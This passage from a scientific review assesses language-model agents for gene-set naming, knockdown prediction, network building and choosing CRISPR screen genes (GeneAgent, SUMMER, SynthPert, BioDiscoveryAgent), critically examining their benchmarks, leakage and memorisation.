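Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, automated part of this fact-checking. Their agent uses a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 as its backbone and works in four steps:

1. **Draft.** GPT-4 receives the gene set with Hu and colleagues' prompt and writes a name and an explanatory text.
2. **Check.** The agent turns the name into claims, such as "ERBB2, ERBB4, FGFR2, FGFR4, HRAS and KRAS are involved in RTK signalling", a route by which growth signals enter a cell. A checking module queries databases with the gene symbols, compares the results with the claim, and labels the claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
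3. **Revise.** The agent keeps or changes the name based on these labels and adjusts the text to match. It then extracts claims about individual genes from the text and checks them, along with the name again.
4. **Summarise.** The agent uses the second round of checks to write the final name and text.

GeneAgent's module has access to 18 databases. To check names, it mostly uses two enrichment tools, g:Profiler and Enrichr, which return the best-fitting terms for a list of genes. To check claims about individual genes, it mostly uses NCBI's gene catalogue, PubMed, and a custom collection covering diseases, protein parts, interactions and complexes. GeneAgent retrieves information to test an existing draft, whereas *SciHorizon-Gene* put abstracts in the prompt before the model answered, which lowered most models' scores.

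### A small average gain

Wang and colleagues compared GeneAgent with the same version of GPT-4 given only Hu and colleagues' prompt. They tested both on 1,106 gene sets: 1,000 from the Gene Ontology, 50 from NeST (a map of interacting proteins in cancer) and 56 from MSigDB (a large collection of gene sets). The sets had 51 genes on average.

A language model for biomedical text, MedCPT, converted each proposed name and each reference name into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two names is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

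similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

| Measure | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, Gene Ontology sets | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Mean similarity, NeST sets | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| Mean similarity, MSigDB sets | 0.722 | 0.736 |
| Names with similarity above 0.9 | 104 | 170 |
| Names with similarity of 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Names for which the reference ranked in the top 10% of candidate terms | 824 | 850 |

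The average improvement over all sets was about 0.02, statistically significant but small compared with the variation between sets. GeneAgent had a clearer advantage in producing names almost identical to the reference. For a set whose reference name is "protein nuclear transport", GPT-4 proposed "telomere maintenance and nuclear transport", while GeneAgent proposed "nucleocytoplasmic transport". The pattern in the table suggests that the checks more often refine a roughly correct name than fix a wrong one.

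Wang and colleagues note that they used gene set releases from 2023 or later, while GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. This is weak protection against memorisation, because the Gene Ontology project began in 1998 and many terms in a 2023 release are much older. However, both systems have the same backbone, so memorisation alone would not explain the difference between them.

GeneAgent could also have looked up the answers. To prevent this, the researchers disabled g:Profiler for the Gene Ontology sets and removed one MSigDB collection from Enrichr for the MSigDB sets.

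These precautions did not cover another test, in which Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list several functions for each MSigDB set and counted how many exactly matched a significant term from g:Profiler. The share rose from 56.0% without extra information to 80.7% with GeneAgent's checking reports in the prompt. But g:Profiler was one of the tools available for writing those reports, so GPT-4 may have copied some of the matching terms from them. The researchers interpret unmatched terms as possible hallucinations, but a true function that no curator has recorded would also fail to match.

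### The expert review and the mouse data

Across all the gene sets, GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims, and the checking module returned a report for nearly all of them. The module labelled 84% of those as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and gave no clear verdict on the other 7%. GeneAgent revised its output for 703 of the 794 sets that had claims without full support.

Experts reviewed the module's decisions on 132 claims from ten NeST sets and judged 122 of the decisions (92%) correct. NIH (2025), the US health research agency whose scientists built GeneAgent, presented this review as confirmation that the agent minimises hallucinations. But the reviewers were instructed to judge whether each decision agreed with the evidence the module had retrieved, not whether the claim was true. If the module rejected a true claim because a database lacked the relevant fact and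 the evidence it did find pointed the other way, the decision could count as correct.

The ten sets were also atypical, in that the module refuted 28 of their 132 claims (21%), compared with 8% overall. The 92% is therefore an estimate of how well GPT-4 reads database records for one type of gene set. Claims from the same set are also not independent.

Wang and colleagues then tried GeneAgent on seven gene sets they describe as novel, from a mouse melanoma cell line. In a blind comparison, two experts found GeneAgent's output more relevant and comprehensive overall than GPT-4's. The experts were not satisfied with either system's output for one set of ribosomal genes. GeneAgent had named it "cytosolic ribosome", which covered only 13 of the 49 genes and left out those for the separate ribosomes inside mitochondria.

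GeneAgent's name exactly matched the reference for two of the seven sets, "Rap1 signaling pathway" and "bacterial invasion of epithelial cells", while GPT-4's matched neither. However, the reference names come from KEGG, a curated database of pathways. The researchers behind the melanoma data had run an enrichment analysis against KEGG, and each test set consisted of the genes that KEGG had linked to one pathway. GeneAgent could query KEGG through both enrichment tools, and the paper does not mention disabling it for this test. Although the experiment was new, KEGG already linked these genes to their pathways, so GeneAgent may have looked up the two names.

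KEGG's names are not always the best descriptions either. Two of the sets have the reference name "Coronavirus disease 2019", but both GPT-4 and GeneAgent named them after ribosomes or protein synthesis. GeneAgent's names covered 33 of 36 genes in one set and all 47 in the other.

### When the database has no entry

A database check is less reliable when the database lacks the relevant fact. GeneAgent's checking module can label a claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, but it has no label for a claim that the databases do not address. If GPT-4 correctly infers that an obscure gene helps repair DNA, but the gene's only annotation is "protein binding", the module may label the claim as refuted, and GeneAgent may then remove it from the answer.

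In their analysis of low-scoring cases, Wang and colleagues report that GeneAgent sometimes rejected an accurate name because the databases were too limited, and sometimes accepted a poor name after consulting an unsuitable database. They do not say how often either happened.

The benchmark could not have measured the problem well. The 1,000 Gene Ontology sets, which make up about 90% of the test sets, each contain the genes that curators have annotated to a term or to one of its more specific terms. Every gene in these sets therefore has a curated annotation for the correct function or a narrower version of it. Disabling g:Profiler removes one way to look up those annotations, but other databases contain many of the same facts. The paper also gives no separate results for genes with few publications.

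Researchers could get a first estimate by grouping the existing claims by the number of papers about each gene, then searching the literature for evidence on the refuted ones. A more direct test would be to hide the annotations of some well-studied genes and count how many true claims GeneAgent withdraws as a result.

Wang and colleagues suggest adding more databases. This would help when one database has a fact that another lacks, but genes with few papers tend to have few annotations in every database, so the same facts would often still be missing. GeneAgent can also search PubMed for facts that curators have not recorded, but it would find little for a gene with two papers. If it could label a claim "no evidence found", it could at least keep the claim as a hypothesis and tell the user that it is unverified.

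It is also unclear how GeneAgent behaves with random genes, because the evaluation had no random or half-random sets. The preprint *GeneAgent* (2024) mentions that its developers did not try removing genes that don't fit the rest of a set. Checks on individual genes might not solve this problem, since every statement about a gene can be true even if the genes are unrelated.

### A statistical test for proposed names

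*An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that does not require a curated gene set for the proposed function. A language model first writes a description of nearly every human protein-coding gene from sentences in PubMed. An embedding model then converts these descriptions and the description of the proposed function into vectors. If the function fits the gene set, the vectors for the genes in the set should be closer to the function's vector than those for other genes are.

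The method requires a p-value below 0.05 and a minimum effect size, measured by Cliff's delta:

δ = P(gene in the set is closer) − P(gene outside the set is closer)

The minimum is 0.147, so if there are no ties, a gene from the set is closer to the function than a gene outside it in at least 57% of possible pairs.

The researchers tested this on 4,146 Gene Ontology sets, replacing more and more of the genes with random ones. GPT-4o proposed up to five functions per set and gave a confidence score for each. Its average confidence fell only from 0.75 for the original sets to 0.69 for completely random ones. The share of proposed functions that passed the statistical test fell from 83.2% to 43.2% when half the genes were random, and to 6.4% when all of them were. Since GPT-4o proposed several functions per set, the chance that at least one would pass for a random set is higher than 6.4%.

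GPT-4o's confidence on random sets contrasts with the 87% refusal rate that Hu and colleagues reported for GPT-4. Tan and colleagues obtained at least 99% of the maximum possible number of functions from GPT-4o at every level of contamination, so it almost never declined. The difference may come from the model or from the prompt, since asking for up to five functions may have encouraged GPT-4o to give all five. The cause remains unclear without a test of both prompts on both models. Either way, a refusal rate measured with one prompt and model is a poor guide to the rate with another combination.

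The statistical test also worked on functions added to MSigDB after the literature used for the gene descriptions was published. Of 136 such Gene Ontology terms, 97.8% had a significant association with their genes. This is good evidence that the method can go beyond existing curated sets, but it still depends on published text about each gene, and a new term can consist of well-known genes. Tan and colleagues do not report how well the method works for genes with few papers.

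### Limits that an agent inherits from its tools

An agent can also get information about an obscure gene from a specialised biological model. These models learn from DNA, protein sequences or cell measurements instead of papers, so they can be useful when nothing has been published about the gene. AlphaFold, for example, can predict a protein's structure from its sequence even if nobody has studied that protein.

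Such models also have gaps, and Cai and colleagues argue that an agent inherits them when it relies on a model's output. Protein databases contain far more sequences from some well-studied branches of the tree of life than from others, and protein models' scores partly reflect this uneven sampling. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on related sequences, but some proteins have no known relatives. Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene expression in single cells, use fixed lists of genes and cannot directly process data from species outside their training. A gene can therefore be obscure in the literature but well represented in sequence data, or the reverse.

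A specialised model's output may not show that a question is outside the model's range. Cai and colleagues cite a test of 614 designed proteins in which structure predictors' confidence scores were poor at separating the designs that worked from those that failed. An agent that accepted only high-scoring predictions would have made many mistakes. A checking step that uses the same kind of model does not solve this. A language model trained to give answers that a biological model scores highly also learns the biological model's errors.

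Whether a system inherits these limits depends on which of its inputs it uses. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) examined six systems that combine a language model with biological data, including BioReason. They found that BioReason was as accurate with shuffled inputs as with the original ones, although 7% of its answers to 1,449 disease questions changed. They also combined DNA from one case with the gene and pathway text from another, and BioReason's answer followed the text in 97.9% of these conflicts.

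Their results for a related system, BioReason-Pro, bear more directly on gene function. It predicts a protein's Gene Ontology terms from its sequence, as processed by the protein model ESM3, and from text that includes predictions by another model, GO-GPT. Shuffling the sequence given to ESM3 made almost no difference to the overall score for 14,102 human proteins (0.855 and 0.856 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the sources disagreed, BioReason-Pro followed GO-GPT 99.7% of the time. It made little use of ESM3's output, even though a simple statistical model could predict the correct functions from that output. BioReason-Pro therefore shares GO-GPT's limits much more than ESM3's. For a little-studied protein, adding a sequence model may not help even if that model contains useful information.

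Prot2Text-V2, which writes descriptions of protein function, is an exception. When a protein's sequence and name conflicted, it followed the sequence in 97.0% of cases. Fang and colleagues also found that further training could raise accuracy without making BioReason or BioReason-Pro depend more on the biological model, so a better benchmark score does not by itself show that a system uses its biological inputs.

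Cai and colleagues propose that developers publish a machine-readable statement of each biological model's limits. It would list the species, types of experiment and conditions in the training data, and include a comparison of the model with simple baselines. Before calling a model, an agent could then check whether the question falls within the model's range. If it doesn't, the agent could use a simpler method or report that no suitable model exists. The proposal still needs testing. Cai and colleagues say that current agent benchmarks mostly cover general data analysis and do not measure whether an agent chooses the right biological model or interprets its output correctly.

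## Predicting gene knockdowns and writing biochemical networks

Biologists often want to know how reducing one gene's expression affects another gene. A database can have good records for both genes and still contain nothing about this effect, so a model that only recalls facts about single genes can't answer the question. *Contextualizing Biological Perturbation Experiments Through Language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) introduces PerturbQA, a benchmark of such questions.

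### How knockdown data become questions

The answers come from Perturb-seq, a perturbation screen that measures the expression of thousands of genes in each cell. In these screens, CRISPR lowered the activity of one gene per cell (a knockdown). Wu and colleagues used published screens of four human cell lines: K562 and Jurkat (both leukaemia), HepG2 (liver cancer) and RPE1 (retina). For each knockdown, they tested statistically which other genes had changed in expression compared with untreated cells.

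Many measured effects are close to noise, so the dataset includes only fairly clear cases. For the K562 cell line, a pair of genes counted as "changed" only if two screens agreed. For the other cell lines, a changed pair needed a p-value below 0.01, and an unchanged pair needed one above 0.1. The dataset includes up to 20 changed genes and 100 unchanged genes per knockdown, and leaves out most knockdowns that changed five genes or fewer.

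Each pair then became a question, such as whether knocking down AARS2 in K562 cells changes the expression of AAK1. The four test sets contain 116,041 such questions, and the answer is "yes" for about 14%. For pairs where expression changes, a second question is whether it goes up or down. None of the knockdowns in the test sets appear in the training data.

Some genes, such as those for stress responses, react to many different knockdowns. A method could score well by learning which genes these are, without knowing anything about the knockdowns. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues calculated a separate score for each measured gene g and averaged the results:

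AUROC(g) = P(a knockdown that changes g gets a higher score than one that does not)

A method that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

### Database summaries and earlier results

Wu and colleagues also built SUMMER, a method that follows a fixed sequence of steps, so it is simpler than an agent. An agent could run the same steps.

First, a large version of Llama 3, a 2024 model, writes two summaries of what seven databases contain about each gene, one covering what a knockdown of the gene might affect and the other what might affect the gene. SUMMER then searches the training data for up to 15 results on related genes, meaning those that share many neighbours in the databases. For AARS2 and AAK1, one retrieved result was that a knockdown of MTIF2, which helps mitochondria make proteins, did not change SPHK1. Finally, a small version of Llama 3 reads the summaries and results,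 works through five guiding questions, and answers.

The table shows the scores for SUMMER and several baselines. GEARS and scGPT are models trained on expression data, and GenePT feeds numerical representations of gene descriptions into a simple classifier. The last row is SynthPert, a later method described below. In each cell, the first number is the score for predicting whether a gene changes, and the second is the score for predicting the direction of the change.

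| Method | K562 | RPE1 | HepG2 | Jurkat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known physical interaction | 0.53 / – | 0.52 / – | 0.52 / – | 0.54 / – |
| GEARS | 0.54 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| scGPT | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| GenePT (gene descriptions) | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3 with summaries only | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.53 |
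| Average of retrieved results, no language model | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
| SUMMER | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.66 |
| SynthPert | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.65 |

Llama 3 did no better than guessing when given only database summaries, and it needed experimental results from related genes to make useful predictions. The comparison is imperfect because the version without these results also had a different prompt and declined to answer 36% of the direction questions. For predicting whether a gene changes, averaging the retrieved results worked nearly as well as SUMMER in K562 cells and equally well in RPE1 cells. The language model helped more with predicting the direction of change, where averaging did no better than chance.

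A newer agent improved on SUMMER only slightly. *Progressive Multi-Agent Reasoning for Biological Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports direction scores of 0.64, 0.60, 0.67 and 0.68 for the four cell lines, in the table's order.

### Genes with thin records

Wu and colleagues combined several databases to give poorly characterised genes some coverage, but they do not break down the scores by how well a gene is annotated. There are still reasons to expect SUMMER to do worse on little-studied genes.

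SUMMER finds related genes through shared neighbours in the databases, so a gene with few recorded neighbours will have poor matches. The prompt also tells the model that a change is unlikely if the two genes' pathways seem unrelated, and a gene with a nearly empty record will usually seem unrelated to any other gene.

In one example from the error analysis, the model was asked about the effect of ABCE1 on CDK11A and noted that the retrieved examples contained little information about the relationship. It concluded that a change was unlikely, but answered "insufficient evidence". Wu and colleagues describe the distinction between abstaining and predicting no effect as a fine one. They attribute most errors to reasoning from overly generic information. For example, the model treated TXNIP as similar to two mitochondrial genes because all three have some connection to oxidative stress.

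### Explanations for wrong predictions

Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025), in *SynthPert*, trained a small model on explanations instead of bare results. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini a knockdown and its true outcome, and asked it to explain the outcome. A second model graded the explanations, and only those rated "excellent" went into the training data. The resulting model scored much higher than SUMMER at predicting whether a gene changes. The same small model scored only 0.59 to 0.60 when trained directly on the results.

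SynthPert's most prominent result is 89% accuracy at choosing between "up", "down" and "no change", but a program that always answered "no change" would be right about 85% of the time, because that is the share of pairs that show no change. SynthPert found 53% of the genes that went down and 14% of those that went up.

The o4-mini model had the opposite problem and predicted "up" too often. It found 62% of the genes that went up, but only 12% of its "up" predictions were correct, about twice the rate from random guessing. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) describes the same tendency in a test with drugs, where some models answered "yes" to more than 80% of questions although "yes" was correct for only 29%. A model asked for a mechanism can usually find a plausible connection between two genes and then treat it as evidence of a change.

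Phillips and colleagues also checked SynthPert's explanations for 10 wrong and 7 correct predictions. Explanations for wrong predictions relied heavily on what they call "super-pathways", broad biological processes of the kind listed in the Gene Ontology, while those for correct predictions described what the two specific genes do. On average, 76% of the statements in explanations for wrong predictions were true, compared with 92% for correct ones. This very small sample suggests that the problem is vague or false links between real processes, rather than invented pathways.

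One of their examples concerns COA5, a gene that helps mitochondria produce energy. SynthPert's explanation connects it to the ribosomal gene RPLP0 through several well-known stress and growth pathways. The reviewers marked one link as false, the claim that two stress responses favour other genes over ribosomal ones. The explanation ends by accounting for a decrease in RPLP0, which the experiment found, but the paper lists the model's prediction as "no change". Unless that is a printing error, the model's answer contradicted its explanation. Ferdinan and colleagues cite SynthPert among their sources for this problem, which they call unfaithful reasoning.

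Phillips and colleagues suggest that SynthPert falls back on broad processes when there is little literature about a gene. They also noticed that when no paper linked a poorly annotated gene to a pathway, o4-mini wrote as if there were no link. They did not compare scores for well-studied and little-studied genes.

The training method may encourage such explanations, because o4-mini was given the answer and had to justify it. In one case, it wrote that CRISPR screens "report no significant change" in the gene VDAC3, an outcome the prompt had just supplied. *AROMA* (2026), a similar project, prompts the model to build a consistent chain of reasoning for the given answer "even when evidence is incomplete".

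*Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) reports a clearer case of a prediction with an invented basis. A model had to predict how knocking down CD3EAP affects RPTOR. It wrongly identified CD3EAP as calpastatin, a protein that blocks certain protein-cutting enzymes, and reasoned that losing it would make these enzymes overactive and ultimately lower RPTOR. An expert found some of the later steps plausible but judged the conclusion unsupported because it depended on the wrong protein. The model may have confused the two because calpastatin's gene symbol, CAST, is also an old alias for CD3EAP. An agent could catch this kind of error by looking up the gene's official record before reasoning about it.

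Such a lookup would not catch a false step later in the chain. *PertReason* (2026), a newer benchmark, pairs each outcome with a reference chain of steps from the perturbation to the affected gene, so it can test the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Asking for a whole network

A biochemical network combines many such relations into one model, such as a model of how a hormone makes heart muscle cells grow. Specialists usually build these networks by hand from papers. In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 could build one from a list of genes.

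The researchers used three published signalling networks as the reference, covering the growth of heart muscle cells, the activation of fibroblasts (cells that produce connective tissue), and mechanosignalling (the response to stretching). The prompt listed all the genes and other components in a network. The model had to take 20 components at a time, list their direct interactions with other components on the list, and label each interaction as stimulation or inhibition. The researchers ran each model ten times per network.

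They then simulated the generated networks and compared the predictions with published experimental results, such as the effect of a hormone on a heart muscle gene. The ranges in the table show the variation between models.

| Network | Reference links found | Experiments predicted by generated networks | Experiments predicted by the reference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle growth | 38–64% | 6–33% | 95% |
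| Fibroblast activation | 24–60% | 17–22% | 82% |
| Mechanosignalling | 29–65% | 6–15% | about 78% |

The simulations did much worse than one would expect from the share of links found. Missing links were enough to cause the failures, because the researchers had first removed every link that was not in the reference network. A signal often has to pass through several steps, and one gap can stop it. If a model has an independent 60% chance of finding each link, it has only an 8% chance of finding all five links in a chain (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Keeping the extra links helped substantially only for the fibroblast network.

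All three models were good at widely shared pathways and at links between hormones and their receptors. They often missed the later steps, in which signals switch specific genes on or off in a particular cell type. In the mechanosignalling network, they also missed many direct responses to stretching, which involve less-studied proteins. Yet they found about the same share of links in this network as in the other two, so how well studied the biology was made more difference within networks than between them.

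The models did better on the core metabolism of *Escherichia coli*, one of the most thoroughly studied bacteria. They found 64–91% of the 66 reactions that involve known genes, counting a reaction only if all its ingredients and their proportions were right. But in simulations, most of the resulting networks could not support growth on any food source. Tewari and colleagues warn that results could be worse for organisms with less published research.

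The study does not compare different wordings of the prompt, although its ten repeats would be a useful baseline for such a test.

### The objection about false additions

The first version of the study reported only recall. One of the peer reviewers, whose comments eLife published with the article, objected that recall doesn't penalize false links. A model could find most of the true links by proposing a huge number of links, leaving a biologist to sort through the wrong ones. The reviewer also pointed out that the prompt listed exactly the right genes. Researchers rarely know the right genes in advance, so a more realistic test would add irrelevant genes and check whether the model leaves them out.

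Tewari and colleagues replied that biological networks are never completely known, so there is no definitive list of genes that don't belong to one. They did not add irrelevant genes, but calculated further measures that count false additions.

Some of these measures reveal little because true links are so rare. The heart muscle network has 191 links among 106 components, out of 106² = 11,236 possible ones. A model that proposed no links at all would be "correct" for 98.3% of the possible links. Precision avoids this problem because it considers only the links that a model proposed. So does the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

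F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini had much higher precision than GPT and Claude, but the three models' F1 scores were similar. This implies that Gemini proposed fewer links, adding fewer false ones but also finding fewer of the true ones. Suppose one model proposes 300 links for the heart muscle network and 115 are correct, while another proposes 100 and 70 are correct. The first has a recall of 60% and a precision of 38%, and the second has a recall of 37% and a precision of 70%. Their F1 scores are almost the same (0.47 and 0.48), but the first would look far better if judged by recall alone.

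Precision is also an imperfect measure, because a link missing from the reference may still be real. GPT and Claude proposed many of the same extra links, which could be discoveries made after specialists built the network or errors the models share. Checking a random sample against recent papers would roughly show how many are real.

The lack of a definitive list also need not rule out testing irrelevant genes. Hu and colleagues mixed random genes into gene sets without proving that every one was unrelated. One could likewise add genes that are inactive in heart muscle cells and count how many links the models give them. A few of these links might be real, but a model that connected the added genes as often as the original ones would be unable to tell them apart. The prompt would have to change first, because its request for "more than 0" interactions discourages a model from answering that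 a gene has none.

### Published networks in the training text

The three signalling networks date from 2012 to 2017 and the *E. coli* network from 2010, so all four are much older than the models. The papers describing them, and many of the older papers they draw on, were probably in the training text. A text model cannot read the arrows in a pathway diagram stored as an image, but captions, articles and database entries often describe the same links in words.

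The models did not reproduce the networks in full. All the runs of all three models together missed 33 of the 191 links in the heart muscle network. A model that finds a link may be recalling it from the network's own paper, from other papers, or from a textbook, and the recall score is the same in each case. The scores are therefore evidence of how well the models can retrieve published links. They are probably higher than the models would achieve on a network that nobody has yet put together, especially one that involves little-studied genes.

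Memorisation is a smaller concern for the original PerturbQA results. Wu and colleagues found that only about 3% of the tested gene pairs have a known physical interaction and about 20% share any annotation, with little difference in shared annotations between changed and unchanged pairs. The answers are therefore hard to look up in databases, but the screens themselves may still have been in the training text. Better evidence against memorisation is that Llama 3 scored at chance without retrieved results, and that SUMMER did no better on the 2022 screens (K562 and RPE1) than on the 2024 screens (HepG2 and Jurkat). But newer models may have an advantage because the PerturbQA questions and answers are now public.

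For networks, one way to reduce the problem is to use a reference published after the model's training ended and separately score the links that no earlier paper describes. Hiding the gene names, as some single-cell tests do, would not work here because the names are the only information the model receives about the genes. For knockdowns, new experiments can supply answers that no model has seen, and an agent that chooses the experiments in rounds can use the results of each round to plan the next.

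## Choosing which genes to perturb with BioDiscoveryAgent

A genome-wide perturbation screen covers about 19,000 genes, of which a handful to a few thousand turn out to be hits. Testing every gene is expensive, so a laboratory may prefer to test a small batch and use the results to choose the next one. Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) built BioDiscoveryAgent, an agent that makes these choices. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

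The usual automated method for this task is Bayesian optimisation. It trains a small machine-learning model on the results so far, then uses a rule to pick the next genes, such as those whose predicted results are most uncertain. BioDiscoveryAgent replaces both the model and the rule with a language model, whose pretrained knowledge gives it an advantage in the first round, before there are any results.

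### How one round works

1. **Prompt.** The agent's prompt states what the screen is looking for, what it measures, how many genes are available, and how many to choose (normally 128). From the second round on, it also lists the genes tested so far and their scores.
2. **Answer.** The language model writes a reflection on the earlier results, a research plan of at most five sentences, and a list of genes.
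3. **Check.** Software rejects any symbol that is not in the screen and any gene that the agent has already tested, then asks the model for replacements. If the model keeps failing, the software adds a summary of the remaining genes to the prompt.
4. **Experiment.** The software looks up the chosen genes in the results of a finished screen and adds their scores to the next prompt.

The agent does this five times, for a total of 640 genes. This involves no new laboratory work, because the original researchers had already tested every gene.

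If the model invents a gene symbol, the check in step 3 rejects it and the agent has to try again, so the symbol does not take up a place in the batch. The final score therefore does not show how often the model invents symbols, and Roohani and colleagues do not report this separately. They do mention that the model often repeats genes it has already tested, which can stall the agent when batches are large.

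They measure success with the hit ratio, the share of all the hits in the screen that the agent has found after T rounds:

hit ratio = |H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ … ∪ H_T| / |H|

Here H_t is the set of hits among the genes chosen in round t, and H is the set of all hits in the screen. If a screen has 500 hits and the agent finds 50 of them, the hit ratio is 0.10. Choosing 640 of 18,939 genes at random would give about 0.034 on average. The ratio cannot reach 1 if a screen has more than 640 hits, so a lower ratio on one screen than on another does not necessarily mean that the agent did worse on it.

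### Results on six screens

Four of the six screens used human T cells, a type of immune cell. Two of these, from one paper (Schmidt, 2022), measure production of the signalling proteins interferon gamma and interleukin-2. The Carnevale screen (2022) tests for genes whose loss helps engineered T cells work under conditions that suppress the immune system, as a tumour does. The CAR-T screen, which was unpublished, tests for genes whose inhibition keeps cancer-fighting T cells from becoming exhausted.

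The other two screens concern how cells recycle the nutrient choline (Scharenberg, 2023) and neurons' levels of tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease (Sanchez, 2021). The Scharenberg screen covers only 1,061 genes, so the agent chose 32 per round instead of 128.

The table shows the average hit ratio over ten runs using Claude 3.5 Sonnet without tools. This was the strongest of the nine models that Roohani and colleagues tried. For each screen, the baseline is the best of eight Bayesian optimisation methods. The percentages are calculated from the paper's rounded values.

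| Screen | Random | Best baseline | Agent | Agent vs baseline | Same, non-essential genes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interferon gamma | 0.037 | 0.088 (DiscoBAX) | 0.095 | +8% | +55% |
| Interleukin-2 | 0.031 | 0.102 (Coreset) | 0.104 | +2% | +45% |
| CAR-T (unpublished) | 0.033 | 0.069 (Coreset) | 0.130 | +88% | +125% |
| Scharenberg | 0.160 | 0.294 (Top Uncertain) | 0.326 | +11% | +22% |
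| Carnevale | 0.036 | 0.047 (Coreset) | 0.042 | −11% | +16% |
| Sanchez | 0.034 | 0.061 (Coreset) | 0.066 | +8% | +17% |

Roohani and colleagues state that the agent beat the best baseline by 21% on average, but the values in their table give about 18%, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. Most of the gain comes from the CAR-T screen, where the agent led by 88%. Its lead on the other five screens averaged about 4%. On the interleukin-2 screen, the difference between the agent and the best baseline was smaller than the usual variation between runs. On the Carnevale screen, the agent found fewer hits than Coreset, which picks genes that are as different as possible from those already tested.

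This comparison somewhat disadvantages the agent, since a researcher planning a new screen would not know which of the eight baselines would do best. When Coreset is the baseline on every screen, the agent's average gain is about 26%. But Roohani and colleagues selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet using its results on these same screens, which favours the agent.

The agent has a clearer advantage when only non-essential genes count as hits. Disabling an essential gene, one that a cell needs to survive, has such a strong effect that the gene shows up as a hit in many kinds of screen, so finding it reveals little about the process under study. On non-essential genes, the agent beat the best baseline in all six screens, by about 47% on average (the paper states 46%) and by about 31% without the CAR-T screen.

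The paper's "Human" baseline is a fixed rule that first takes genes from a few pathways related to the task, such as interferon gamma signalling, and then uses enrichment analysis to find more. It did worse than random choice on four screens and matched it on the CAR-T screen. On the Carnevale screen it matched the agent overall and beat it on non-essential genes (0.049 against 0.044). No person chose the baseline's genes, so these results are not evidence that the agent chooses genes better than a biologist would.

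In another test, the agent had to find pairs of genes whose joint knockdown affects cell growth more than their separate effects would predict. It picked 32 pairs per round from 100,576. After five rounds, it found 40.0 hits on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45.1 with Claude 3 Haiku, a cheaper model, compared with 16.4 for random choice. Roohani and colleagues ran no other baseline on this task.

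### What the unpublished screen rules out

Five of the screens come from papers published between 2021 and 2023, so their results could have been in the training text of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. The CAR-T data could not have been in that text, because Roohani and colleagues had generated the data and not released them. The agent still had its largest lead on this screen, where eight of the nine backbones beat the best baseline.

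This is good evidence that the agent can do well without having memorised the data set, though it does not rule out some memorisation of the other five. But if memorised results had helped a great deal, the agent should have had a larger lead on the published screens than on the unpublished one, and its lead was smaller. On the Carnevale screen, which had been public for about two years, it did only slightly better than random choice.

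The rest of the model's pretrained knowledge could still have helped. The prompt stated that the goal of the screen was to find genes that let T cells resist exhaustion, and researchers had already published a lot about which genes and pathways cause exhaustion.

### Is uneven literature the reason for uneven results?

Roohani and colleagues write that the agent tends to do better on some cell types than others, "likely due to variations in scientific literature coverage". They did not test this explanation, and their results do not fit it well. The agent's best result relative to the baselines (CAR-T) and its worst (Carnevale) both come from T cells. The baselines, which do not use the literature, also did little better than random choice on the Carnevale screen, so the hits in that screen may be hard to predict.

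A direct test would group each screen's hits by the number of papers about the gene and calculate the hit ratio for each group. If the explanation is right, the agent should find a much larger share of the well-studied hits than of the little-studied ones, and the baselines should show a smaller difference. The hits are already known, so the test would need only the existing records of which genes the agent chose.

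Newer models provide some indirect evidence. In *AssayBench*, De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026) turned published CRISPR screens into 1,920 ranking tasks. A model receives a description of a screen and must list the 100 genes most likely to be hits, without feedback. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average score of any single model on screens published after 2021, and it did better on screens from highly cited papers. After accounting for citations, the year of publication made little difference.

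De Brouwer and colleagues consider this consistent with memorisation, since other papers are more likely to discuss the findings of a highly cited screen. Highly cited papers may also tend to study popular topics, which the model could know well without having memorised the screen. Language models also lost more of their performance on 19 screens released after September 2025 than a specially trained neural network did. The language models still did best overall on these screens, so memorisation cannot be the only reason for their success.

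The same study found that every language model tested chose too many disease-associated genes compared with the true hits. This suggests that the models favour well-studied genes, though the result doesn't compare well-studied hits with little-studied ones.

### Task description, results, or both

To find out what the agent relies on, Roohani and colleagues compared three versions of it on the interferon gamma screen. One received the task description but ignored all results, another received the results but not the purpose of the screen, and the third had both. They used 30 rounds of 32 genes to see how the differences developed.

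With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the version with both kinds of information did best. The task description helped most in the early rounds, and the version with only results started slowly but eventually overtook the one with only the description. The paper shows these results as curves. It gives exact hit ratios for an older backbone, Claude v1, on two screens:

| Information given to Claude v1 | Interferon gamma, after 10 / 20 / 30 rounds | Interleukin-2, after 10 / 20 / 30 rounds |
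|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 0.048 / 0.073 / 0.087 | 0.061 / 0.085 / 0.107 |
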